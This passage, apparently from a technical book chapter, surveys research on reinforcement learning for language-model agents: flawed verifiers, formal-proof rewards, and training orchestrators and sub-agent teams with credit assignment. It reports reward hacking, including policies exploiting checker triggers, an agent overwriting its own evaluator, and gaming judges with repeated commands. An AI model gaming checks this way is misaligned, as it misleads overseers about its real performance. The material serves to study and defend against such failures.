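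In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to a perfect checker to test how such errors affect training. They trained two small models on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which they could always compute the true score. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the models' final performance. False rejections also delayed learning, even when the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while the OLMo model added repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

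False passes did more damage. When the checker passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", the policy opened with that word and still reasoned mostly correctly, but its accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the policy wrote text that looked like code and made up the output, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with the correct checker.

Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how well attempts containing the trigger scored on the true measure. Training collapsed when these attempts were common at the start and scored worse than average. Rare triggers that accompanied bad work usually faded, so training would reinforce the fake reports in the example only if they appeared often enough early on.

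The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. In one test, the checker accepted sums that were close to the right answer. Egashira and colleagues then changed it to accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, which reduced the number of false passes at the start. The results got worse, apparently because the policy learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

When the correct checker was used on one step in ten, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. A developer with an accurate but expensive check could use it on only some steps, but may need to run it often to prevent a collapse.

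### Rules make mistakes too

The flawed checker in those experiments was a program, so the argument against exploitable errors also applies to rules, which have many errors.

Programs that compare answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science, where the same answer can take many forms. Rejecting correct answers is still safer than accepting wrong ones. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a rule rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The slope a − b, the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones, is therefore about 0.90 for the rule and 0.50 for the judge.

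Test suites tend to err the other way, since a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report an audit by Rajan of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues in open-source software. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an attacker that kept revising its attempts found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Having a language model write better tests is not an easy fix, because 61.9% of the model-written repairs in the same audit rejected the correct patch.

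A model may satisfy an incomplete rule while getting most of the task wrong. In a toy task from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, but the rule checks only the last pair. An answer with five wrong pairs can earn the full reward, and further training on that rule will not correct the errors.

Agents that can edit files can also change the checker. In an experiment by Wu and Tang that Gupta and Joshi include, the policy could overwrite the program that evaluated it. It ended up hacking 99.9% of the time and actually solving 1.2% of the problems.

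Holes in a test suite don't always ruin training, however. C. Zhang trained a policy with tests that passed some wrong programs. The training reward was 8.4 points too high, but accuracy on new problems barely changed, and the false passes did not increase over 800 steps. Developers can also fix the holes they find. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which stricter graders for tool-using agents cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing success.

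The harder problem for advocates of rules is that rules don't cover every task. Verma concedes that a program mostly can't check open-ended helpfulness, and chose most of the tasks in the book partly because a program could check them. Most of the studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed concern mathematics. The evidence for verifiable rewards therefore comes mainly from the tasks that suit them best. Gupta and Joshi also found no studies in their survey that measured how checker errors affect the training of agents.

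A rule can also accurately check the wrong thing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a reward that relies on a perfectly accurate log of an agent's searches but an out-of-date store of information, so the agent is rewarded for confidently retrieving an old fact.

### Proofs as rewards

Unlike tests, a formal proof covers every possible input. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to write programs together with proofs. Each task comes with a formal specification of what the program must do. A verifier breaks the specification and program into separate claims, called proof obligations, and tries to prove each one.

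A proof check can still be a poor reward. Early in training nearly every attempt fails, and a pass-or-fail reward gives an almost complete proof the same score as a program that doesn't compile. The policy can also cheat by changing the specification. One task asks for the first position of a value in a list, or the list's length if the value is absent. If the policy deleted the clause that rules out earlier matches, a program that always returned the length would pass.

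Ma and colleagues deal with the first problem by rewarding the weighted share of obligations that the verifier can prove. If a task had only three equally weighted obligations, proving two would earn 0.67 instead of 0. They fix the list of obligations in advance so that the policy can't raise its share by adding trivial ones. For the second problem, they run an audit that compares the specification with the original and looks for claims the program assumes without proof. The scores rank every kind of attempt:

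| Attempt | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof, specification unchanged | 0 to 1 |
| Altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Claims assumed without proof | −2 or lower |

The share of programs that passed rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on held-out tasks from DafnyBench, a set of human-written programs with proofs. With a pass-or-fail reward and otherwise identical settings, the share reached 71.0%. A frozen model that specialises in completing proofs also helped the agent, and accounts for 4.8 points of the 93.5%. The comparison is good evidence that a rule can give partial credit without a judge.

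Someone still has to write the specification. The median specification was 16 lines long in DafnyBench but 117 in SWE-Proof, which covers changes to real Python projects. A specification can also differ from what its author meant, and then a valid proof proves the wrong thing. On SWE-Proof, the trained agent proved every held-out program, but each program was a simplified model of the change. When the agent also had to produce a patch for the actual project, the patch passed the project's own tests on 72.5% of issues, up from 59.6%.

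### Letting rules limit the judge

Several designs check answers mainly by rule and use a judge for a smaller task. TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, rechecks only the answers that a rule has rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that this improved the trained policy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. TinyV recovers correct answers in unusual formats, but it can also accept wrong answers that the rule had rejected, and how often it does so is unreported.

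Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, used a judge only to rank attempts with the same test result. The tests give each attempt 1 or 0. The policy, acting as the judge, then compares pairs of its own failed attempts, using the correct patch as a reference, and looks for signs of progress such as searching the right files. These comparisons move a failed attempt's reward by at most 0.15 in either direction, so no failure can score as high as a pass. After 400 training steps, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 34.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 32.1% when it trained on tests alone. Random adjustments of the same size did not reproduce the gains.

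The limit protects less than it seems to when every attempt in a group fails. The attempts' rewards then differ only because of the judge's ranking, and dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, scales even tiny differences up to full strength. Wu and colleagues also describe a method that skips this division, which keeps the judge's influence small. With either method, a policy that always fails a task learns only what the judge prefers.

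*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) extended checking to the steps of an agent's work. The agent first explores the task and writes a plan. A model translates the plan into Lean 4, a language for formal proofs, as a series of stages, each with conditions that should hold when it ends. Lean or Python code checks the conditions that a program can decide, and a model judge assesses the rest.

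Each attempt gets an outcome reward of 1 or −1, and each stage gets 1 or −1. The reward for a step combines them:

- successful attempt: 1 + 0.5 × stage reward
- failed attempt: −1 + 0.2 × stage reward

A success earns 0.5 or 1.5, and a failure −0.8 or −1.2. The stage rewards apply only when none of the attempts in a group succeed or at least 75% do, because the outcome alone provides little training signal in those groups. The plan's tokens get only the outcome reward, which removes a direct incentive to plan easy stages.

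A third set of checks applies to individual tool calls. Code detects patterns such as repeated or empty commands and lowers the reward for that step to −1 or below, even if the attempt succeeds. Penalizing specific steps partly addresses the credit assignment problem. These checks can only lower the reward, so the policy can't earn extra reward by satisfying them.

Wang, Friedland and colleagues added the tool-call checks because the policy could game the judge. If a condition called for repeated attempts at a fix, for example, the policy could run the same test several times to satisfy it. In a 30-step experiment on software tasks, the full system reached 56.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 49.4% without the checks. Training without them increased repeated commands by 66.8% compared with the untrained model, but such behaviour almost disappeared when the checks were included.

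The full system also did better than training on outcomes alone. In the software experiment, the outcome-only policy improved for 15 steps but fell back to near its starting level by step 20, while the policy trained with the full system kept improving. These runs were short, and a longer or better-tuned outcome-only run might not have fallen back. The larger 27-billion-parameter model rose from 69.6% to 77.3% on TerminalBench-2.1, a set of command-line tasks, but this compares the model before and after training, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the step rewards.

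The tool-call checks catch only the tricks their designers listed. If a policy found a different way to satisfy the judge, the count of repeated commands would not detect it.

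## The case for training an orchestrator over frozen sub-agents

When a team of agents attempts a task, the developer has to decide which agents to update using the score that rules and judges give the attempt. Moonshot AI updates the orchestrator and keeps the sub-agents frozen, a method it introduced with Kimi K2.5 and calls Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, a help page for the product that now runs on Kimi K3, still lists PARL as the training method and gives a limit of 300 sub-agents.

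Moonshot wanted K2.5 to handle tasks too long for one agent. A single agent takes its steps one after another, so reading three times as many web pages takes about three times as long. It may also reach its step limit or fill its context before it finishes. Sub-agents can read at the same time, each in its own context, and the orchestrator receives only their results.

### How PARL trains the orchestrator

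The orchestrator in *Kimi K2.5* can search the web, browse and run code itself. It also has one tool that creates a sub-agent from a name and a system prompt describing its role, and another that assigns the sub-agent a task. Each sub-agent works alone and returns a single message. The orchestrator can assign many tasks at once, and it defines the sub-agents' roles as it works.

In one demonstration, Moonshot gave K2.5 a 24-hour recording of a video game, split into 32 files, and asked for a web page with a timeline of events. The orchestrator created 32 sub-agents, one per file, and each extracted frames and saved its notes. The orchestrator read the notes, created nine more sub-agents to cut clips, and built the page. Its reasoning cites a file with an instruction to use parallel sub-agents for videos of 25 MB or more, so the decision to delegate was not entirely its own.

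During training, the sub-agents run on fixed checkpoints, which are saved earlier versions of the policy. Their messages count as observations, so in the notation π(a | H) they become part of the history H, like a web page or a command's output. The actions a are the orchestrator's own tokens, including the instructions it writes for others. The update makes those tokens more or less probable and isn't applied to the tokens the sub-agents wrote.

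Moonshot gives two reasons for this design. The first is that credit is unclear, because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show which sub-agents worked well. Freezing the sub-agents avoids penalizing good work for someone else's mistake, as in the earlier bank statement example, where one sub-agent's misread dates would count against the nineteen that read correctly.

The orchestrator is still penalized for the misread dates, even if its plan was sound. But the sub-agents have the same weaknesses throughout training, so over many attempts the orchestrator can learn which instructions reduce mistakes. For example, it might learn to state each bank's date format. Freezing the sub-agents also leaves fewer decisions to assign credit to. Zhang argues that the contribution of any one decision gets harder to detect as more decisions share a reward. If an orchestrator takes 15 steps and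 its sub-agents take 500, PARL has to divide the credit among 15 steps instead of 515.

The second reason to freeze the sub-agents is to avoid unstable training. If they learned at the same time as the orchestrator, the same instruction would produce different work from one week of training to the next. For example, an orchestrator might learn to write long instructions because its sub-agents misread short ones, and the sub-agents might then learn to handle short ones. When the sub-agents are frozen, the orchestrator can learn how they behave and rely on it.

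Frozen sub-agents still have to run in every attempt, which takes a lot of compute, so Moonshot trains the orchestrator with small sub-agents first and switches to larger models later. The switch changes the sub-agents' behaviour, which freezing was supposed to keep constant, although Moonshot chooses when this happens. An orchestrator trained with weak sub-agents might divide work more finely than strong ones need, and Moonshot doesn't report how well its orchestrator adapted to the larger models.

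Moonshot's training software runs a sub-agent's work as an attempt nested inside another attempt, and it can manage up to 100,000 agent tasks at once. *Kimi K2.5* lists agent judges as another use for these nested attempts, so the software could support them by early 2026. The report doesn't say whether Moonshot trained K2.5 with an agent judge.

The training tasks also favour delegation, because a single agent would struggle to finish them within its limits on steps and tool calls. Some require a wide search across many independent sources, while others require a deep search with several lines of reasoning that come together at the end. Moonshot also added tasks that involve analysing long documents and downloading large numbers of files.

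According to Moonshot, the prompts for these tasks never include an instruction to work in parallel, but the tool descriptions may have included one. In Moonshot's evaluations, the description of the tool for assigning tasks included an instruction to launch several agents at once "whenever possible". If Moonshot used the same description in training, the orchestrator did not have to discover parallel work on its own.

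### Paying the orchestrator to delegate

Even on these tasks, an orchestrator may never learn to delegate. At first it splits tasks badly, so it succeeds more often by doing everything itself. Training then reinforces working alone, and the orchestrator gets fewer and fewer chances to improve at delegating. Moonshot calls this *serial collapse*. To prevent it, PARL adds two bonuses to the reward for the task:

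r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The first term, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, so it keeps practising delegation while it is still bad at it. If this were the only bonus, the orchestrator could earn reward by creating many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully, which Moonshot calls *spurious parallelism*. The r_finish term counters this by rewarding the share of assigned subtasks that the sub-agents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of these two bonuses. The last term, r_perf, scores the final result.

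Moonshot hasn't published its reward weights, so the example below uses invented numbers. Both weights start at 0.3, and the table shows the average reward for three ways of working.

| Way of working | r_perf | r_parallel | r_finish | Reward with λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.3 | Reward with λ₁ = λ₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial work | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Real delegation | 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
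| Empty delegation | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.10 |

With the bonuses, real delegation gets more than twice the reward of serial work, although its result is worse. K2.5's algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward. In a group with one attempt of each kind, the mean is 0.56. Only real delegation scores above that, so it is the only kind that training reinforces.

Without r_finish, real delegation would earn 0.60 and empty delegation 0.40. Adding r_finish widens the gap from 0.20 to 0.41. But empty delegation still earns 0.03 more than serial work, so training would slightly favour it if the orchestrator had not yet found a useful way to split the task.

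The orchestrator could also exploit r_finish by assigning trivial subtasks, such as repeating a sentence. If the sub-agents finished them all, this empty delegation would earn a reward of 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.70. Real delegation would still earn more, but the gap would be much smaller. A high completion rate shows that the subtasks were feasible but is only weak evidence that they helped.

Moonshot therefore lowers both weights to zero during training, so that only the task result counts at the end. If the weights in the example fall together, empty delegation starts to earn less reward than serial work when they reach about 0.27. Real delegation earns more than serial work until about 0.06, so the orchestrator has most of the decline to get better at it. The orchestrator will keep delegating after the bonuses end only if delegation's success rate has by then risen above the 0.4 of serial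 work. If it is still at 0.3, training will return the orchestrator to working alone, which is then the better choice.

Zhang considers such bonuses useful only as temporary support, because a trained orchestrator could exploit any bonus strong enough to start delegation. If the bonus weights fall too early, serial collapse can return, and if they stay high too long, the orchestrator can settle into collecting bonuses. Zhang found no principled schedule for lowering the weights in the literature and suggests tying it to measured progress instead of the number of training steps.

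Zhang's survey also misreads r_parallel as a reward for "genuine speedup over a serial baseline". *Kimi K2.5* labels the term an "instantiation reward", meaning a reward for creating sub-agents. If r_parallel rewarded speedup, an orchestrator could not earn it by creating idle sub-agents, so Moonshot would have had less need for r_finish. Measuring speedup would also require estimating how long one agent would take to do each task alone.

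Moonshot's wording may have added to the confusion. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, a help page for a later model, lists "True parallelism achieved" as one of three parts of the reward. It also describes serial collapse as handing everything to one sub-agent, while in the K2.5 technical report the term means that the orchestrator does everything itself. Moonshot may have changed the reward for K2.6, but the technical report is the better guide to K2.5.

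### Counting steps along the longest branch

Speed enters PARL through a limit on *critical steps*, which count only the longest of the branches that run at the same time. An episode consists of stages. In each stage t, the orchestrator takes S_main(t) steps, usually one, and may launch a group of sub-agents, of which the i-th takes S_sub,i(t) steps. The stage isn't over until the slowest sub-agent finishes, so:

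critical steps = sum over all stages t of [S_main(t) + max_i S_sub,i(t)]

Suppose an episode has three stages with one orchestrator step each. In one stage the orchestrator launches four sub-agents, which take 10, 12, 8 and 30 steps. The agents take 63 steps in total, but the episode has only 33 critical steps: the orchestrator's 3 plus the longest sub-agent's 30. If the orchestrator splits the longest job between two sub-agents that take 15 steps each, the total is still 63, but the number of critical steps falls to 18. Splitting the 12-step job instead would leave it at 33, because the 30-step job would still be the longest.

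Dividing real work usually adds steps. If each half of the long job needed five extra steps of preparation, each would take 20 steps. The critical steps would fall only to 23, and the total would rise to 73.

Moonshot limits the length of an attempt by counting critical steps. An attempt that runs out of steps is likely to fail, so critical steps affect r_perf even though they are not a term in the reward formula. If the limit were 40, an agent that did all 63 steps alone would run out, while the original four-way split would fit. In its launch post for *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot says it wanted a bottleneck that would make sequential execution impractical.

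This pressure can continue after the bonuses end. In the reward example, serial work might succeed only 40% of the time because many attempts run out of steps. Moonshot's evaluation limits can have a similar effect. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web research questions, the orchestrator could take at most 15 steps while each sub-agent could take 100, so the orchestrator had little choice but to delegate.

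The limit does little to prevent wasted computing. Zhang says that critical steps penalise spurious parallelism, but the formula merely gives no benefit for it. Suppose the orchestrator in the example launched twenty more sub-agents alongside the original four, and each stopped after one step. The total would rise from 63 steps to 83, but the critical steps would stay at 33. PARL's limit therefore restricts waiting time but not extra parallel computing. That suits a user who wants a quick answer, but it could work poorly for a developer who pays for every token.

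Moonshot's training curves show accuracy and the average amount of parallel work rising together, as one would expect if the orchestrator were learning to delegate usefully. They are weaker evidence that parallel work is better in general, because Moonshot chose tasks and limits that put serial work at a disadvantage. The curves also don't show the bonus weights, so it is unclear how much of the rise happened while the orchestrator was still earning extra reward for creating sub-agents.

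### What Moonshot has not disclosed

The K2.5 report leaves out much of what another developer would need to reproduce PARL. It gives no values for λ₁ and λ₂ and no schedule for lowering them. It names r_parallel and r_finish but doesn't give their formulas, so it is unclear whether r_parallel grows with every sub-agent and who decides that a subtask is complete. It also omits the sizes of the small and large sub-agents and the limit on critical steps during training.

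The lack of controlled comparisons matters more for the argument over freezing. Moonshot did not publish a run in which the sub-agents learned too, or one without either bonus. It also did not compare the PARL-trained orchestrator with one that had the same tools but no PARL training. It reports that K2.5 with sub-agents beats K2.5 alone on three benchmarks, but that comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effect of having more agents.

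Moonshot's two reasons for freezing are plausible, and the second has some outside support. Zhang cites Dr. MAS, a study in which ordinary GRPO became unstable when it trained several agents together. But Moonshot has not shown how much stability its method gained from freezing, or how much performance it lost.

### Testing different decisions from the same point

Freezing the sub-agents doesn't show which of the orchestrator's decisions were good. Zhang points out that when an orchestrator creates sub-agents, that attempt doesn't show what would have happened if the orchestrator had continued alone. Comparing it with a separate attempt doesn't isolate the effect of creating sub-agents, because the two attempts may have differed before that decision.

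In *E3-ORCH*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by going back to a decision and trying alternatives. Like Moonshot, they trained only the orchestrator and treated the frozen sub-agents, which they call executors, as part of the environment. The orchestrator first sets a milestone, an intermediate goal it can check. It then plans the subtasks, notes which depend on others, and assigns each to an executor. Independent subtasks run at the same time. After the executors return their results, the orchestrator sets another milestone or gives its answer.

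Training starts with two complete attempts at a task. The algorithm picks decisions at random, keeps everything that happened before each one, and has the orchestrator decide again and continue to the end. The new decision sometimes replaces both the milestone and the plan, and sometimes only the plan. With four branches at a time and two rounds of branching, this produces 16 new attempts. The attempts form a tree in which alternative decisions share the same past.

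Three rewards then score each decision. The performance reward is based on the attempts that followed the decision. It is the estimated probability that the decision has a higher success rate than an imaginary one followed by the same number of attempts, all of which failed. One success in one attempt gives a reward of 0.83, two in four gives 0.92, and four in four gives 0.996. A simple average would rank one in one above two in four, although a single success could easily be luck.

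The cost reward compares the cost of what followed a decision with the average for its alternatives, then divides the difference by the alternatives' standard deviation. Cost is the number of tokens the executors wrote, with a higher price per token for the more expensive executor. The completeness reward is 1 if the decision is correctly formatted and can be carried out, and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues normalise the three rewards separately, then add them with weights of 1.0, 0.1 and 0.1.

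This system gives no reward bonus for creating sub-agents. Idle executors also count against a plan, whereas they may not be counted in PARL's critical-steps metric. Instead, the orchestrator is instructed in its planning prompt to prefer parallel work. After training, between 16.7% and 40.4% of executor calls ran in parallel, depending on the benchmark. The competing systems ran none in parallel, but the prompt and plan format may account for much of that difference.

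Liu and colleagues also publish the kind of comparison that is missing for PARL. The table shows the average success rate for each group of benchmarks, followed by the thousands of tokens used per task. The interactive tasks are household chores and online shopping in simulated environments.

| Version | Mathematics | Interactive tasks | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.3%, 6.2 | 66.5%, 3.3 | 14.2%, 10.4 |
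| Separate attempts instead of a tree | 48.8%, 7.8 | 62.3%, 4.4 | 10.0%, 11.8 |
| No cost reward | 50.6%, 11.3 | 65.1%, 5.7 | 13.5%, 12.9 |

Replacing the tree with separate attempts lowered success by about four points in every group. This supports Zhang's point that an orchestrator learns more from alternatives that share the same earlier steps. Removing the cost reward had a smaller effect on success but raised token use by 24% to 82%. An orchestrator trained only on results may therefore succeed almost as often but waste many tokens.

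Dividing the work into milestones also helped. When the orchestrator had to plan the whole task at once instead, success fell by 6.0 points in mathematics, 5.8 on interactive tasks and 3.9 on research questions. The full system beat the best competing method on every benchmark, by 0.7 to 3.8 points, but not all of that lead came from its rewards.

Keeping the sub-agents out of the training also has a practical advantage, since the orchestrator can direct sub-agents that it never trained with. Liu and colleagues trained an orchestrator with sub-agents based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and then replaced them with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Success on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing and other tools, rose from 20.5% to 45.7% without retraining the orchestrator. The best competing method reached 43.1% with the same new sub-agents. PARL also depends on this kind of transfer, because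 it trains the orchestrator over earlier checkpoints, while the sub-agents in the released product are based on K2.5.

The orchestrator also learned to choose between two anonymous executors, one described as weaker and cheaper. In the published configuration, both are the same model, but the more expensive one has twice the context length. Over training, the cheaper executor's share of calls rose from 59% to 75% on a set of mathematics problems and fell from 55% to 32% on household tasks.

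The experiment used small models, and even the full system answered only about one research question in seven with the Qwen executors. Larger orchestrators may need less help working out which decisions were good. Liu and colleagues kept the executors frozen in every version, so their results show how to train an orchestrator over frozen sub-agents, but not that freezing them is better than training the whole team.

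### Learning to delegate from examples

An orchestrator can also learn to delegate without reinforcement learning. *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an orchestrator that can only delegate a subtask or finish with an answer. It has no tools for doing the work itself, so serial collapse in Moonshot's sense can't happen, but even a trivial step requires a sub-agent.

For each subtask, AOrchestra's orchestrator creates a sub-agent by specifying its instruction, context, tools and underlying model. It creates one sub-agent at a time and waits for the result. Each stage therefore has only one branch, so the critical steps equal the total steps and no time is saved through parallel work. AOrchestra still tests whether a model can learn delegation separately from the work itself.

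Ruan and colleagues collected 2,000 examples of orchestration by Gemini 3 Flash and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to imitate them. Gemini 3 Flash also served as the sub-agent, with its parameters frozen. The system's accuracy on GAIA rose from 57.0% to 68.5%, and because the sub-agent was unchanged, the gain came from changes in how the orchestrator delegated. But the average cost per task rose from $0.36 to $0.68, and the orchestrator tried to delegate 56% more often, so some of the improvement may have come simply from more attempts.

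A stronger model still did better without any fine-tuning. With Gemini 3 Flash as the orchestrator, the system reached 80.0% at $0.79 per task. Ruan and colleagues also improved an orchestrator by having another model rewrite its prompt based on earlier attempts. That raised accuracy from 72.1% to 75.2% and lowered the cost from $0.70 to $0.57, without changing any model's parameters.

Part of an orchestrator's skill is deciding what to tell each sub-agent. On 50 GAIA tasks, the system scored 96% when the orchestrator selected the relevant context, 86% when sub-agents received only their instructions, and 84% when they received the orchestrator's whole history. Too much information hurt performance about as much as too little, although 50 tasks is a small sample.

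Imitation avoids the problem that Moonshot's r_parallel bonus addresses, because the examples already show a model delegating and the trainee doesn't have to discover by trial and error that delegation can work. But imitation requires a capable orchestrator to copy, and copying alone gives the trainee no way to learn when its teacher delegates badly. Ruan and colleagues note that developers could train the same orchestrator with GRPO instead.

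## The case for training the whole team

A frozen sub-agent learns nothing from the attempts it takes part in. If it tends to ignore the second half of a long instruction, or to leave its sources out of its report, it will still do so when training ends. The orchestrator can learn to work around these habits but can't correct them. Advocates of joint training want sub-agents to get better at their own work, including following instructions, reporting back and checking one another.

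Some teams use one model for every role, with a different prompt for each, so every update changes all the agents. Others give each role its own model. Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Deep Research* that sharing a model may limit performance, because a planner and a web searcher deal with very different material. But separate models are harder to train. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *AgentJet* that most training software updates only one model at a time, although developers increasingly build teams that mix models of different sizes, such as a 32-billion-parameter planner with a 7-billion-parameter executor. Their system, built at Alibaba, can train several models from the same attempts.

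With either kind of team, the developer faces the problem that Moonshot avoided by freezing its sub-agents: a shared reward doesn't show who helped.

### Dividing a shared reward

The simplest method gives every agent the same credit. MAGRPO, which extends GRPO to teams, runs the whole team several times on one task. As *MAS-OPD* (2026) describes the method, it takes the reward still to come at each turn, subtracts the group's average, and uses the result to update every agent:

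advantage at turn t = reward from turn t onward − group mean

If the only reward comes at the end, the advantage is also the same at every turn. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies this rule as Peshkin and colleagues' policy-gradient method, a method that predates language-model agents.

Giving every agent the team's reward can work, because over many attempts helpful behaviour appears in successes more often than unhelpful behaviour does. But agents learn slowly this way, and an agent that does nothing still gets credit when its teammates succeed. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that shared rewards can encourage such free-riding.

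Suppose sub-agent A finds documents and sub-agent B checks the figures in them. The team's average reward is 1.0 when both work, 0.6 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone, and 0 with neither. An equal split would credit each with 0.5, although A contributes more.

*Counterfactual credit* compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The simplest version removes one agent and measures how much the reward falls. Suppose agents A and B earn 1.0 together. Without A, the reward falls to 0.2, so A's credit is 0.8. Without B, it falls to 0.6, so B's credit is 0.4. A would earn 0.6 alone and B would earn 0.2, so working together adds another 0.2. Both agents get credit for that 0.2, so their credits add up to 1.2, more than the team earned.

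The *Shapley value*, from the theory of cooperative games, divides it between them. It imagines the agents joining the team one at a time and averages what each adds over every possible order:

A = ½ × 0.6 (joining first) + ½ × (1.0 − 0.2) (joining second) = 0.7

B = ½ × 0.2 (joining first) + ½ × (1.0 − 0.6) (joining second) = 0.3

The two methods differ most when agents duplicate each other. If either of two agents could do the whole job alone, removing one would change nothing, so measuring credit by removal would give both 0. Their Shapley values would be 0.5 each.

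Training depends less on these averages than on how an agent's credit varies between attempts, because subtracting the agent's mean credit removes any constant part. If B returns an empty report and A finds the answer anyway, a shared reward reinforces the empty report, while removal gives B no credit for that attempt.

Both methods need extra rollouts. Removal takes one more run for each agent, so a group of eight attempts with twenty sub-agents each would need 168 runs instead of eight. Exact Shapley values require a result for every subset of the team, and there are four subsets for two agents but more than a million for twenty. A single run also returns only 0 or 1, so estimating an average such as 0.6 takes many runs. Even ten would leave a standard error of about 0.15.

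### Removing one agent at a time

SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), takes its name from Shapley values but actually computes removal credit. In the example above, it would give A and B 0.8 and 0.4, not 0.7 and 0.3. One model, Qwen3-8B, plays both a planner and the workers that search the web and run code for it. After each attempt, SHARP hides one worker's contribution, gets a new answer, and subtracts the new result from the original one. Each worker then receives:

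reward = 0.9 × team result + 0.9 × removal credit + 0.1 × validity of its tool calls

Tool calls aside, SHARP gives a worker 1.8 if the team succeeds only because of it, and −0.9 if the team fails only because of it. A worker that makes no difference still gets 0.9 when the team succeeds, so SHARP weakens the incentive to free-ride but doesn't remove it. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. SHARP then standardizes each agent's rewards using that agent's own mean and standard deviation before a GRPO-style update.

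On MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, SHARP scored 50.8%, compared with 47.0% for MATPO, a similar team trained with a shared reward. Over four benchmarks, SHARP averaged 32.6% and MATPO 30.8%. Giving removal credit only to the planner raised the MuSiQue score to 47.6%, and giving it only to the workers raised it to 48.0%, so most of the gain required both. The test set had only 200 questions, so the whole gain amounts to seven or eight of them.

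Computing the credit roughly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. The trained team used about 9% fewer tokens per question, which would offset some of that extra computation once the team is in use.

Even after training, only 13% of sub-agent calls turned a failure into a success, and 4.4% turned a success into a failure. The other 83% made no difference to the result. Some of those calls may have been useless, and others may have duplicated each other's work, but removal credit can't distinguish between the two cases.

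Mistakes in the reward also carry over into removal credit. One test question asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker reported, correctly, that formal parties did not yet exist, and the team answered accordingly. The answer key evidently listed a party. *Who Deserves the Reward?* presents the worker as an example of a harmful sub-agent, one without whose report the team scored better.

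Li and colleagues tested removal credit on a smaller team of two agents, one to think and one to solve. Removal credit often improved results in mathematics, but the gains varied across models and datasets.

### Replacing one message at a time

Removing an agent measures whether its presence helped, but the agent needs to learn which of its possible messages would have helped most. C3, the method in *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), therefore replaces single messages. It goes back to the point where an agent wrote a message, samples alternatives from the same policy, and lets the rest of the team finish the task after each one. E3-ORCH did something similar for the orchestrator's decisions, but C3 does it for every agent.

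The advantage of a message is its average result minus the average for the alternatives:

advantage of message j = mean reward after j − mean reward after the other messages

Chen and colleagues used C3 to train a pair of agents in which a Reasoner writes a plan and an Actor writes the solution. For each problem, the Reasoner writes two plans and the Actor writes four solutions from each. Suppose three of the solutions from plan 1 are correct and only one from plan 2 is. The plans average 0.75 and 0.25, so their advantages relative to each other are +0.5 and −0.5. C3 compares each solution with the other three from the same plan. A correct solution from plan 1 gets 1 − 2/3 = +0.33, while the one correct solution from plan 2 gets 1 − 0 = +1. The Actor therefore gets a larger advantage for succeeding with a poor plan, while the Reasoner still gets a negative advantage for writing it. Under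 MAGRPO, both agents would get +0.5 for a successful attempt, whichever plan it used.

Reusing the plans keeps the cost down. The two plans and eight solutions make ten messages, while eight separate attempts would need sixteen.

With responses limited to 512 tokens, the pair trained with C3 solved 82.8% of MATH-500, averaged over five training runs. MAGRPO reached 74.5%, and MAPPO, which uses a value model, reached 69.3%. On GSM8K, which is easier, C3 and MAGRPO tied at 93.4%. Chen and colleagues also trained one pair per method with a 2,048-token limit. Across four benchmarks, C3 improved on the starting model by 2.3 points and MAPPO by 1.2, while MAGRPO became unstable late in training. C3's advantage at 512 tokens may partly reflect how well each pair learned to fit its work into a short response.

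Assigning credit is harder in larger teams. Chen and colleagues measured whether C3 ranks alternative messages the same way when it repeats the continuations, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. With four alternatives and four continuations each, agreement on the team's first message was 0.64 for two agents, 0.15 for a chain of five, and 0.01 for a chain of ten. Agreement fell mainly because the first agent's wording had almost no effect on the final answer in the longest chain, so there was little to learn from it. But a developer would still have to run those continuations, and a fixed number of runs has to cover more decisions as the team grows. For example, eight runs aren't enough to try two alternatives for each of five decisions.

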